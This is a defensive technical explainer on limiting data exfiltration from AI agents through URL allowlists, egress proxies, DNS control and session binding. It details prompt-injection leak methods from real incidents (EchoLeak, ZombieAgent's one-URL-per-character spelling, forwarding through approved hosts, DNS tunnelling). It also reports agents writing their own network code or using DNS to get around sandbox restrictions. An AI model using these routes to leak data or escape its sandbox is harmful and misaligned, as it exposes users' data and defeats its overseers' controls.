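A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which points the client to a different URL. Sites use redirects when pages move, and most HTTP clients follow them automatically. If the fetcher checks only the address the model supplied, an approved site can redirect it to a URL that isn't on the allowlist.

In April 2026 an advisory reported this fault in LangChain's text splitters, software that cuts documents into pieces for a language model. According to GCVE, one function validated the URL it received and then fetched it with redirects enabled. The validation worked, but it covered only the first request and not any that redirects could trigger.

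Redirects can carry data out as well as bring an internal page in. Some sites have a link that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains, often to count clicks. If an approved host has such a link, the model can write a URL that starts at the approved host and gives a stranger's address, with part of a ticket in it, as the destination.

Refusing every redirect is the simplest defence, but then the agent loses access to a page whenever the documentation team moves it. Checking each redirect as if it were a new request lets the agent follow pages that move within approved hosts. The fetcher should also limit how many redirects it follows in a row, perhaps to three, so that two pages that redirect to each other cannot trap it in a loop.

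### Approved hosts that forward requests

All of these checks apply only to the client's own connection. An approved host may have a service that fetches another address for the caller. That second request starts from the approved host's network, where the client's allowlist has no effect.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats, had this weakness in 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the account by Aim Labs, the team that found the flaw. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. Its instructions to the model were worded as if meant for the employee, and Microsoft's injection detector missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, the model put private data from its context into the address of an image.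 A filter that removed outside links and images didn't recognise one way of writing them. Because browsers load images automatically, the employee did not have to click anything.

At this point an allowlist stopped the leak. Copilot's web page came with a *Content Security Policy*, which lists the hosts the browser may contact, and the browser refused to load an image from the researchers' server. The list that Ravia published has 29 distinct entries for images, 11 of them wildcards. The researchers found that one approved host, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address given to it in a request. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the researchers' server with the data in the address. A SharePoint service did much the same, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the outsider's site.

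Nothing had checked the destination inside the request. A redirect check would not have helped, because the browser never received a redirect. Exact matching might have helped, since the policy approved the Teams service through the wildcard `*.teams.microsoft.com`. If Microsoft had listed only the Teams hosts that Copilot needed for its images, the forwarding service might have stayed off the list. But if Copilot needed that host for link previews, an exact entry would also have let the request through.

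According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fully fixed it on its own servers in May. Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

A year later, researchers at the security company Varonis found a flaw with the same pattern in Copilot's enterprise search. They called it SearchLeak, and the Cloud Security Alliance republished their account. The forwarder was Bing's image search, which the policy also approved and which sent requests from Microsoft's servers to an outsider's address. Bing had been on the image list that Ravia published in 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its servers, and Varonis had demonstrated the flaw but found no real attack. After fixing one forwarding service, Microsoft evidently did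 not remove or restrict all the others on the list.

Reviewers should therefore ask whether any service on a host fetches addresses that callers supply. Translation tools, image resizers and link previews often do. If the documentation team added a preview tool to its site, the company could block the agent from it with a path limit, or the team could give the tool its own allowlist.

Forwarding can also begin after the agent has finished. Chat services such as Slack and Telegram can fetch any link in a message to show a preview, and PromptArmor warns that a link written by an agent can leak data this way before anyone clicks it. If the support company delivered answers through such a service, it would have to turn off previews or check the links in each answer against $D$ before sending it.

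### Approving whole URLs

An allowlist entry that names only a host still lets the model put data in the rest of the URL. Exact matching can instead compare the whole URL, so the model can only choose among existing URLs and cannot add anything to them.

OpenAI uses this approach for ChatGPT. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) gives two objections to lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites support redirects, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. People also visit far more sites than any list contains, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which can train users to click through without thinking.

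The redirect objection applies only to a check that stops at the first host, and can be resolved by repeating the check at each redirect. The objection about users is harder to answer for a general assistant, whose users may ask about any page on the web. It is weak for the support agent, which needs four hosts and shows its customers no warnings.

An earlier site list for ChatGPT had the same weakness as Antigravity's entry for `webhook.site`. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how ChatGPT could send a user's chat history to an approved site whose logs an attacker could read.

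The newer method uses a crawler, a program that finds public web pages by following links. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to fetch a URL automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact URL. The fetch goes ahead if it has; otherwise, the system has the agent try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI says a URL that was public before the conversation began is "much less likely" to contain that user's private data.

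OpenAI claims only that this method prevents the agent from quietly leaking user data through the URL itself. The method does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general.

With such an index, the support company could let its agent open some of the customers' links again. The agent could open a public article, but a private dashboard would not be in the index, so the customer would still have to upload it as a file. However, the agent would again contact servers that strangers control, and those strangers would see which of their pages it requested and when.

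### What a choice among fixed URLs can carry

A fixed URL contains no private data, but the choice of one URL over another can. If an outsider controls two approved pages and sees the agent open one of them, the outsider learns one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. With $N$ pages, $k$ requests can form $N^k$ different sequences, so the most they can carry is

$$\log_2 N^k = k \log_2 N \ \text{bits}.$$

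Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that this was a practical problem for ChatGPT. OpenAI had responded to an earlier leak by forbidding ChatGPT to modify URLs, so it could open them only exactly as provided, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. But the rule did not restrict who could provide the URLs. Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, put 37 ready-made URLs in an email, one for each letter, each digit and the space. The injected text had ChatGPT spell out private data by opening these URLs in turn, which the rule allowed.

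With 37 URLs, each request carries up to $\log_2 37 \approx 5.2$ bits, so leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes 50 requests. With 1,024 URLs, each request carries up to 10 bits, and the key takes 26. If a host entry allows any path, the model can leak the whole key in one request, because 43 characters from a set of 64 are enough to encode it. Fixing the URLs makes the leak slower and much easier to notice, but a short secret still gets out quickly. A ten-digit phone number holds about 33 bits, which takes seven requests with 37 URLs and four with 1,024.

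Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, an Ars Technica article from January 2026, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly. This stops an attacker from inventing 37 addresses for one email, but it does not stop an attacker whose website already has 37 indexed pages.

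OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak in its technical paper on the method, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, as Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Rehberger, who described the one-URL-per-letter trick in 2023, points out that a larger blog probably already has enough indexed pages and that an attacker could extend the code to thousands of URLs. He still considers the new method a significant improvement.

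Rehberger proposes two further limits. The system could cache each page for a few minutes, so that only the first request for it reaches the site's server, or it could bar the agent from opening the same URL twice in one session. Either way, an outsider sees each URL at most once per session, though with caching this holds only if the cache lasts the whole session. The number of possible sequences of $k$ visits among $N$ URLs then falls from $N^k$ to $N!/(N-k)!$, because each visit leaves one fewer URL to choose from.

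For 37 URLs this makes a real difference. Visiting all of them in some order carries

$$\log_2 37! \approx 143 \ \text{bits},$$

and letting the agent stop early adds less than two bits. One session can no longer leak a 256-bit key, although two sessions could, and 143 bits is still enough for four phone numbers. If the requests also arrive in a scrambled order, the outsider learns only which pages the agent opened, at most 37 bits. These figures count only the choice and order of pages. The time between requests could carry more.

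Barring repeats does almost nothing when the attacker has a large set of URLs. With 1,024 indexed pages, there are about $2^{259.5}$ ordered sequences of 26 different pages, so the agent can still leak the key in 26 requests. Radware also describes a version with a separate URL for each character at each position. A string of ten letters or digits then needs 360 URLs, but the agent never has to repeat one, and the requests can arrive in any order.

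A cap on the number of requests limits the leak even when the set is large, because $k$ requests to a set of $N$ URLs can leak at most $k \log_2 N$ bits. If the support company let its agent open indexed pages but allowed only three fetches per session from each outside site, an attacker with 1,024 pages on one site could get at most 30 bits per session, slightly less than a phone number contains. An attacker with several sites could get more, so the cap should cover all outside sites together.

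Serving pages from the crawler's stored copies would close this channel completely, because the attacker's server would receive no request. The agent would sometimes read an old version of a page, which hardly matters for a public article that a customer linked to last week. But an old copy of the status page would make the agent's answer wrong during an outage, so the company should keep fetching that page live from its own server.

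## Enforcing the list outside the agent

The support company's web fetcher now checks every address it receives, but it can't check requests made by other tools. Suppose the company gives the agent a fourth tool that runs short Python programs, so that the agent can search the large log files customers upload. The model writes these programs, and they can open network connections without going through the fetcher's check.

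An allowlist in the prompt could only influence what the model writes, and the model doesn't write all the code that runs. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) counts more than 270 third-party packages in Amazon's code interpreter, and a compromised package could connect to an attacker as soon as a program loads it. Models also sometimes write their own network code. Kovacs's *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reports that a research model at OpenAI did so.

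### One way out

The standard remedy is to leave the program only one way to reach the network. The company runs it in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that has no route to the internet. The environment's single connection leads to a *proxy*, a program outside it that makes requests on behalf of others. If a program in the sandbox wants a page of the manual, three things happen:

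1. The program asks the proxy to connect it to `docs.vendor.example` on port 443.
2. The proxy checks the name and then the address, as the fetcher's own code does, and logs the decision.
3. If both checks pass, the proxy connects to the site and passes data between it and the program.

Many programs read the proxy's address from an environment variable, but nothing forces them to. A program that ignores the variable would connect directly on an ordinary computer, but in the isolated environment it gets no connection. The list is stored on the proxy's side, so even a program with full control of the sandbox can't edit it. Redirects to another host need no special code, because the program has to ask the proxy for the new host like any other.

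According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code's sandbox connects to the internet only through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine, which leads to a proxy. The operating system applies the limits to every script and subprocess that a command starts. Docker's *Network policies* describes a proxy on the user's computer that handles HTTP and HTTPS. Docker blocks other traffic from the sandbox, so a program that uses a database's own protocol can't reach an outside database.

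At Vercel, a cloud hosting company, the host machine diverts every outgoing TCP connection and name lookup through a firewall that runs outside the sandbox, so the program doesn't need to know about a proxy (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*).

The arrangement also needs to limit file access. If a program can edit the sandbox's settings or a script that runs whenever a shell starts, a later command may run with wider access. Anthropic therefore pairs file isolation with network isolation.

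Some sandboxes allow internet access by default, so a company that buys one shouldn't assume it will block unlisted connections. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes unrestricted internet access as the default policy. Docker's documentation for an experimental release uses "allowlist mode" for the setting that permits everything not specifically blocked.

### What each enforcement point can see

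A proxy is one of several places to enforce an allowlist, and these places differ in how much of a request they can read. In a post on X about Vercel's design, cramforce goes through the main options.

A traditional firewall reads only the numeric address and port, so it works for any protocol but can't distinguish between cloud customers who share an address. Combining address rules with name rules doesn't necessarily restrict access further. On Vercel, the two apply independently, so a program can reach any address in an approved range without a check on the name.

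A name resolver, the service that turns host names into addresses, can block lookups of names outside $D$, but a program that already has a host's address doesn't need to look it up.

Alternatively, the proxy can read the hostname from the start of the encrypted connection. TLS, the encryption beneath HTTPS, begins with a handshake in which the client normally gives the name of the host it is connecting to, in an unencrypted field called *Server Name Indication* (SNI). The proxy can compare this name with $D$ and pass the rest of the connection through unread. This method also works for databases such as Redis and Postgres when they use TLS.

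The weakness is that the client supplies the name. A program could state an approved name while connecting to an unrelated address, so the proxy must check that the address belongs to that name. An HTTPS request also contains a second, encrypted host name, which may differ from the first. If a provider serves many customers from the same machines, a client can name one customer's site in the handshake and request another's in the encrypted part, a technique known as *domain fronting*. Vercel notes that many providers reject mismatched requests, but its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Domain fronting matters for the storage entry on the support company's allowlist because the company's uploads are on a shared cloud.

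A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare both names, read any credentials and enforce the list's limits on method and path.

The table shows how each enforcement point, working alone with the company's four entries, would treat six actions by a program in the sandbox. The firewall also permits the resolver's address, and both proxies verify the address behind a name.

| Action | Firewall on addresses | Name resolver | Proxy that reads SNI | Proxy that decrypts |
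|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the manual | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Connect to a stranger's numeric address | Refuse | Not seen | Refuse | Refuse |
| Look up a name that contains part of a ticket | Allow | Refuse | Not seen | Not seen |
| Name another customer's storage at an address already known | Allow | Not seen | Refuse | Refuse |
| Name the company's storage but request another customer's inside | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
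| Submit the feedback form on the documentation site | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The decrypting proxy blocks everything it should except the name lookup, which never passes through it. So the company also needs to control name lookups, whichever proxy it chooses.

### What decryption costs

An HTTPS site proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority the client trusts. To decrypt traffic, a proxy has to take the site's place. It presents its own certificate for `docs.vendor.example`, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The program in the sandbox will accept the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the authority that signed it. The proxy must also check the real site's certificate, because the program no longer can.

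Anyone who obtained that authority's private key could impersonate any site to the programs that trust it. Cloudflare (2026) limits this risk by creating a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox and keeping its key in a process outside the sandbox. Vercel also creates one per sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops.

Some programs stop working because they reject the proxy's certificate. An application with *certificate pinning* accepts only particular certificates for its own service. Others carry their own list of certificate authorities, and someone has to add the proxy's. For pinned applications, Docker offers a bypass for named hosts, which passes their encrypted traffic through unread. The proxy still checks the host and port, but it can no longer detect domain fronting or add credentials to requests. That loses fairly little for a single-purpose host, but a bypass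 for `github.com` hides which account receives the data.

Reading only the server name avoids these certificate problems but has its own gaps. Vercel can't filter unencrypted HTTP by name, so customers who need unencrypted HTTP have to approve an address range. A newer TLS extension, *Encrypted Client Hello*, hides the requested name, which Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* describes as a blind spot for server-name filtering. The handshake then usually shows a name shared by many of the provider's customers. An exact list refuses that name unless someone has approved it, so the page probably won't load. If someone approves the shared name to fix the page, the proxy can no longer tell those customers apart.

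Every proxy also adds some delay. Blaxel, which sells sandboxes, cites benchmarks of the Istio proxy system in which the proxy added 3 milliseconds at the median and 20 at the 90th percentile under heavier load. Ten calls in a row at the median would delay the support agent by about 30 milliseconds, which a customer waiting for a written answer wouldn't notice. The delay might matter more for a coding agent that downloads hundreds of packages.

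In return, the proxy can hold the company's keys. The ticket search needs one to log in to the ticket service, and any program that holds a key can leak it. In Vercel's policy format, the company could keep the key outside the sandbox like this:

```json
{
  "allow": {
    "tickets.vendor.example": [
      {
        "match": {
          "path": { "exact": "/v1/search" },
          "method": ["POST"]
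        },
        "transform": [
          { "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer TICKET_KEY" } }
        ]
      },
      { "response": { "statusCode": 403 } }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule adds the key to searches after they leave the sandbox. The second refuses every other request to that host. The company needs the second rule because Vercel still forwards a request to an approved host when no rule matches, but without the key. The key can still read every customer's tickets, so this rule protects the key but doesn't separate A's data from B's.

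A proxy that holds keys also becomes a more valuable target. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that a third-party agent kit that a developer had already approved could receive an update that sent the developer's real keys to an attacker. In effect, the approval of the old version also covered the new destination. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, the affected keys included those for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

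### Name lookups that nobody filtered

The fetcher looks up only approved names, because a lookup can itself carry part of a ticket out. A resolver that doesn't know a name forwards the question until it reaches a server run by the domain's owner, who may be an attacker. One label, the part of a name between two dots, can hold 63 characters. Even with only letters and digits and no distinction between capitals and small letters, that is about

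$$63 \times \log_2 36 \approx 326 \ \text{bits},$$

so a single lookup is enough for a 256-bit key.

AWS left this channel open in AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents. AWS originally promised that the tool's "Sandbox" mode provided "complete isolation with no external access." Ordinary connections failed, but BeyondTrust's researchers found that the resolver still answered queries for public names. They used the queries to send data out of the sandbox and the answers to send commands in. The amount of data at risk depended on the permissions a customer had given the tool. The default role in AWS's starter kit could read all the customer's storage and stored secrets.

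BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November and then withdrew it. In December it decided to change the documentation instead, explaining that the sandbox needed name lookups to reach S3, Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April. Reaching S3 did require some lookups, but the resolver didn't have to answer for every name on the internet. Hadad (2026) describes the same weakness in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, based on separate research at Palo Alto Networks.

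AWS declined to fix Sandbox mode and recommended "VPC mode", which runs the tool inside the customer's own private network. This lets customers control lookups, but tests of the modes by the blog haitmg.pl on 26 April 2026 showed that VPC mode still leaked unless the customer had also set up a DNS firewall, which refuses lookups for unapproved names.

Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, found the same default in an AWS network with no internet gateway and no public address. The routing table had no route out, but the network's built-in resolver still answered queries for `example.com` until a DNS firewall blocked the name. An administrator who checked only the routes would have missed this and thought the network was closed.

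Docker's own sandboxes applied the allowlist to HTTP and HTTPS, but their embedded name server forwarded lookups for any name without checking the list (OSV, *CVE-2026-12039*, 2026). *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused tool-using work with its most capable models after an agent used an unintended lookup route.

The simplest fix is to give the sandbox no resolver. A program that sends hostnames to a proxy doesn't need one, because the proxy does the lookup after checking $D$. Where programs must look up names themselves, as on Vercel, the resolver should apply the same list as the proxy. Vercel does this when a policy lists domains, and its "deny-all" mode blocks all lookups. But a policy with only approved address ranges leaves lookups unrestricted, even if every range is private.

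The support company's log-search tool can run without network access because the file reader can copy a customer's log into the sandbox for the Python program to search. The company therefore gives that sandbox an empty list and no DNS resolver. The three older tools each get their own environment and proxy rules, so each program can reach only the hosts listed for it.

### Approved servers that pass data on

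In October 2026, the security company AIR reported a way to get data past Vercel's filter while the sandbox contacted only an approved server (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). In the demonstration, a program in the sandbox sent the approved server a specially made certificate. Processing the certificate caused the server to send a request containing the data to an attacker's server.

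The firewall checked which server the program contacted, but nothing checked the certificate or what it would cause that server to contact. Microsoft's Copilot leaked data through Teams in much the same way, except that here the server forwarded data while handling a certificate. A reviewer who asked only whether the host offered link previews or translation would have missed this forwarding.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel needed time to work out how. Vercel had no fix when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October, and AIR had found no evidence of real attacks. A decrypting proxy would probably block this particular route, because it opens its own connection to the server and would not normally pass on the program's certificate. Vercel would then have to decrypt traffic to every approved host, whereas it normally does so only for hosts with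 special rules.

GitLab (2026) analysed a case in which agents under evaluation left their sandbox through flaws in an approved package proxy, a server that downloads software for them. A company that runs such a server should patch and monitor it as carefully as the proxy that holds the list, because it also connects to the outside.

### Anthropic's three designs

Isolation has other drawbacks besides certificates, and how much isolation is worthwhile depends on where the agent runs and who is watching it. In May 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of its own isolation choices. Simon Willison, a software developer who often complains that sandbox products lack thorough documentation, praised the account because it let readers judge how far to trust each design (Willison, 2026).

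Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* covers three products. In claude.ai, the chat service, code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container with gVisor, a layer that separates programs from the machine's operating system. Files last for one session, and the code can't access the user's computer. Anthropic therefore worries mainly about protecting its own systems and isolating customers from each other.

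Claude Code works on a developer's own computer, where it needs files and a shell to be useful. At first, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed them, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

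Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses isolation features of macOS and Linux. Commands inside it can write only to the working folder and, by default, can't reach the network. In the company's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't show whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully. Some of those prompts are still about network access, because Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new domain.

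According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in web fetcher follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may prompt the user to approve rerunning it outside the sandbox, unless the user has turned that option off. Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

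The boundary also has to exist before the agent reads anything from outside. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code processing a project's files too early. In one case, a project's settings could start a command before the user had decided whether to trust the folder. The fix in all three cases was to leave the project's settings unread until the user agreed to trust the folder.

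An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why approval by the user isn't enough. A researcher sent an employee a plausible request with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to mark it as suspicious, and a detector for text that contradicts the user would not have flagged it. A network limit would have blocked the transfer regardless of who requested it, unless the employee also approved the new destination.

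Cowork, the third product, does general office work for people who may not understand shell commands. Asking them to judge each command would give little protection, so Anthropic runs the agent's code in a full virtual machine with its own operating system. The virtual machine exposes only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder to the agent. The user's credentials stay outside, and the machine gets a limited token for each session.

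Originally, the agent's main program also ran in the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved that program outside and left only code execution inside. It moved local MCP servers out as well, so the virtual machine's limits don't cover them. Because the virtual machine is isolated, business customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

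Anthropic concludes that the standard isolation layers held while the parts it built itself failed, including the allowlist proxy that let Cowork upload files to an outsider's account. That is a good reason to use a well-tested proxy and keep custom code small, but the standard layers can fail too. In October 2026, Vercel's chief executive confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that many virtual machines rely on. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports the researcher's claim that the flaw let a program inside a virtual machine take full control of the host.

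A program that escaped its sandbox could also switch off a firewall on the same host. The support company can guard against this by running its proxy on a second machine and letting the first machine connect only to the proxy. The escaped program could then still reach only the endpoints on the list.

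## Issuing a session and tying it to an identity

The support company's proxy now limits which hosts the agent can reach, but it doesn't distinguish a search on behalf of a user at A from one on behalf of a user at B. To do that, the company has to identify the user on every call and record which tenant's data the conversation may use.

### An identifier, a credential and a scope

The session check uses three values that developers often confuse: an identifier to find the session, a scope to limit what the session may read, and a credential to prove who is calling. After sign-in, the credential is usually a token, a piece of data that the sign-in service issues and the caller attaches to each request.

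On many websites, one cookie both identifies a session and grants access to it, so anyone who presents the cookie gets the session. This works reasonably well while the cookie's value stays in the browser's cookie store. An agent's session identifier tends to be copied to more places, including logs, error reports and sometimes the text the model reads. As it spreads, presenting it becomes weaker evidence of a person's identity.

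The official Python library for MCP accepted an identifier as proof in this way. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), two of the library's HTTP connection methods found a session by its identifier alone. Each request also carried a token, but the library never checked that the token's owner was the one who had opened the session. A signed-in caller who learned the identifier of another user's session could send requests in that session and, with one of the two methods, read the answers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10.

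Version 1.27.2 of the library records the principal that created each session. Any other principal that tries to use the session gets the same "not found" reply as for an identifier that doesn't exist, so a caller can't learn that a guess was right. OSV warns that the library always records which program connected, but records the user only if the server's token check supplies one. This matters for the support company because users at A and B all connect through the same web application. If the company forgot to pass on the user, the updated library would treat both firms as one principal and wouldn't separate their sessions.

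Most of the other official libraries had the same gap. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026), a March advisory about the Ruby library, reported that only two of the ten, those for C# and Go, tied sessions to users. Most of the rest checked only that the identifier existed. In the Ruby library, a second connection with the same identifier replaced the first, so later tool results went to the second connection and the original user received nothing. Version 0.9.2 fixed this.

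Identifiers for things other than sessions need the same check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) describes an experimental feature for long-running tasks in the Python library. The feature did not check which session had created a task, so any connected client could read another client's results or cancel its work.

### Signing in

A session starts when the user at A signs in, either with a password and a second factor or through A's own sign-in system. The sign-in service issues a token that identifies both the user and the service. The company should treat that pair as the principal, because two sign-in services may each have a user 4821. The company then looks up the user's tenant in its own customer records. No text from the user or the model should affect the result.

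Most users belong to one tenant. The engineer entitled to both firms' tickets chooses A from a menu before the conversation begins, and the session gets the scope $\{A\}$. If she also needs to work on B's problem, she opens a second session. The agent has no tool that changes the scope, so a page it reads can't cause it to switch tenants.

ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use for their help desks, had a serious flaw at this stage. Its customers' employees can talk to ServiceNow's chatbot from other programs, such as Slack. The other program presents a secret, and ServiceNow then links the program's user to a ServiceNow account. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, reports that the connections for AI agents came with the same secret for every customer and required only an account's email address to link a person to that account.

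The shared secret identified only a program. ServiceNow's linking step accepted a user's email address as a credential, even though colleagues, suppliers and strangers all know it. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore give instructions to agents that ran with the administrator's permissions.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025, and within a week ServiceNow replaced the secrets and removed an especially powerful example agent. When ServiceNow published its advisory in January, The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of real attacks.

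AppOmni advises companies to require a second factor whenever they link accounts, which would have prevented the impersonation even if the attacker knew the secret. If the support company offers its agent through Slack, each user should sign in once on the company's own page, and the company should store the link between the user's Slack account and their account with the company. Matching accounts by email address would be more convenient, but the company would then depend on how carefully Slack verifies those addresses.

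### A random identifier

After sign-in, the server creates a session identifier with the operating system's cryptographic random number generator. It ignores any identifier the browser sent with the sign-in request, because an attacker might have planted a known one in the browser beforehand.

If the identifier has $b$ random bits, it can take $2^b$ equally likely values. Suppose that $S$ sessions are live and an attacker makes $r$ guesses per second. The average time until a guess matches some session is about

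$$T = \frac{2^b}{S \, r}.$$

With 10,000 live sessions and a million guesses per second, far more than the company's server should tolerate, this gives:

| Random bits | Average time to the first match |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.4 seconds |
| 64 | 58 years |
| 122 | $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ years |
| 128 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ years |

With a 64-bit identifier, an attacker has an almost 2% chance of guessing a valid one in the first year, even if it takes 58 years on average. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, recommends at least 128 bits for any identifier that works without a login. One of Alexander's examples is the common UUIDv4 format, which is 128 bits long but has only 122 random bits, because the other six mark the format. As the table shows, the six-bit difference has no practical importance.

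The formula assumes that every value is equally likely, which can be far from true even for a long identifier. In oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to a C++ web framework, the session identifier was the memory address of the object that held the session. JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, says in its advisory *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) that such identifiers are neither unique nor cryptographically secure. The address is a 64-bit number, but it doesn't belong in the table's second row, because programs reuse memory and a new session can get the address of one that has closed. Somebody who had held the old session would then know the new session's identifier without guessing.

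In this case, a predictable session identifier let an outsider inject text into another person's agent. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains that the server sent the results of the outsider's requests to the legitimate user's client. In JFrog's demonstration, a user asked Claude for an image-processing package and received one the outsider had chosen.

The flaw affected servers that used one of the library's two connection methods, and an attacker needed network access to the server. JFrog scored it 6.8 out of 10, and its October 2025 advisory listed no mitigation. JFrog recommends using identifiers with at least 128 random bits and properly separating and expiring sessions.

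Randomness protects a session identifier only against guessing. Somebody could still copy the identifier from a log, so the server also has to check the caller.

### Storing the session and checking each call

The server stores the identifier with the verified user and tenant. For the user at A, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "id_hash": "SHA-256 of the session identifier",
  "issuer": "https://login.vendor.example",
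  "user": "4821",
  "scope": ["A"],
  "last_used": "2026-12-07T09:12:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-07T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The record contains a hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the identifier, so a stolen copy of the table doesn't reveal any working identifiers. Before the application runs a tool, it checks the call against this record:

```text
authorise(call):
    caller = verify(call.token)
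    s = sessions.find(hash(call.session_id))
    if s is missing or s.principal != caller: refuse as "not found"
    if s has expired: delete s and refuse as "expired"
    if s.scope is not within entitlement(caller): refuse
    s.last_used = now
    return s.scope
```

As in the fetcher, the check refuses the call if any line raises an error. It looks up the user's current entitlement on every call, so if the engineer loses access to A's account at noon, her open session for A stops working at her next call. When the check passes, the tool uses the returned scope to restrict its database query.

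The application takes the token and the identifier from the user's request and passes them along in its own code. Neither appears in the model's context, so injected text can't point a search at another session.

### Returning the answer to the right caller

A server can check every call correctly and still leak data if it sends an answer down the wrong connection. This happened with the official TypeScript library for MCP. According to GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), some developers created a single connection handler, called a transport, and used it for all their clients. The transport recorded which connection was waiting for which request number. But the library's clients number their requests from zero, so two clients that connected at the same time used the same numbers. The second client's entry then overwrote the first's, and the answer to the first client's request could go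 to the second client.

This could happen without an attacker. Suppose the support company had shared a transport in this way, and users at A and B had sent their first requests within the same second. The server would have checked A's session, found A's tickets and sent them to B. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* notes that answers could go to the wrong client even when the server had authorised each request correctly. The session check described at the start tests only whether a record may enter a session, so it would have approved this read.

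A related fault arose when developers gave each client its own transport but shared one server object among all clients. Messages the server sent while a tool was still running, such as progress reports, could then reach the wrong client.

Version 1.26.0 of the library raises an error when a developer reuses a server object or transport unsafely, so a server with this mistake now stops working and the developer can see why. The fix is to create a new server object and transport for each request or, if the server keeps sessions, for each session. This adds some work per request.

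Updating one library may not be enough, because other packages can bring in an old copy. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) reports that versions of the package mcp-handler before 1.1.0 still accepted the faulty library. The company can test for this kind of fault by having two invented customers send many requests at once and checking that each answer goes to the customer who sent the request.

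### Expiry and revocation

A session should end automatically. The support company might set limits of 30 minutes without activity and eight hours in total. The idle limit protects a user who walks away from a shared computer, and the total limit stops a thief from keeping a stolen session active indefinitely. Short limits annoy users and can interrupt an agent in the middle of a long task. When that happens, the application can keep the conversation and continue after the user signs in again.

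Alexander recommends telling the model plainly in the error message when an identifier has expired, so that it can start afresh instead of retrying in vain. The Python library's fix avoids revealing to strangers that an identifier exists. The check above does both by comparing the caller with the session's owner before checking the expiry time, so only the owner can see the "expired" error.

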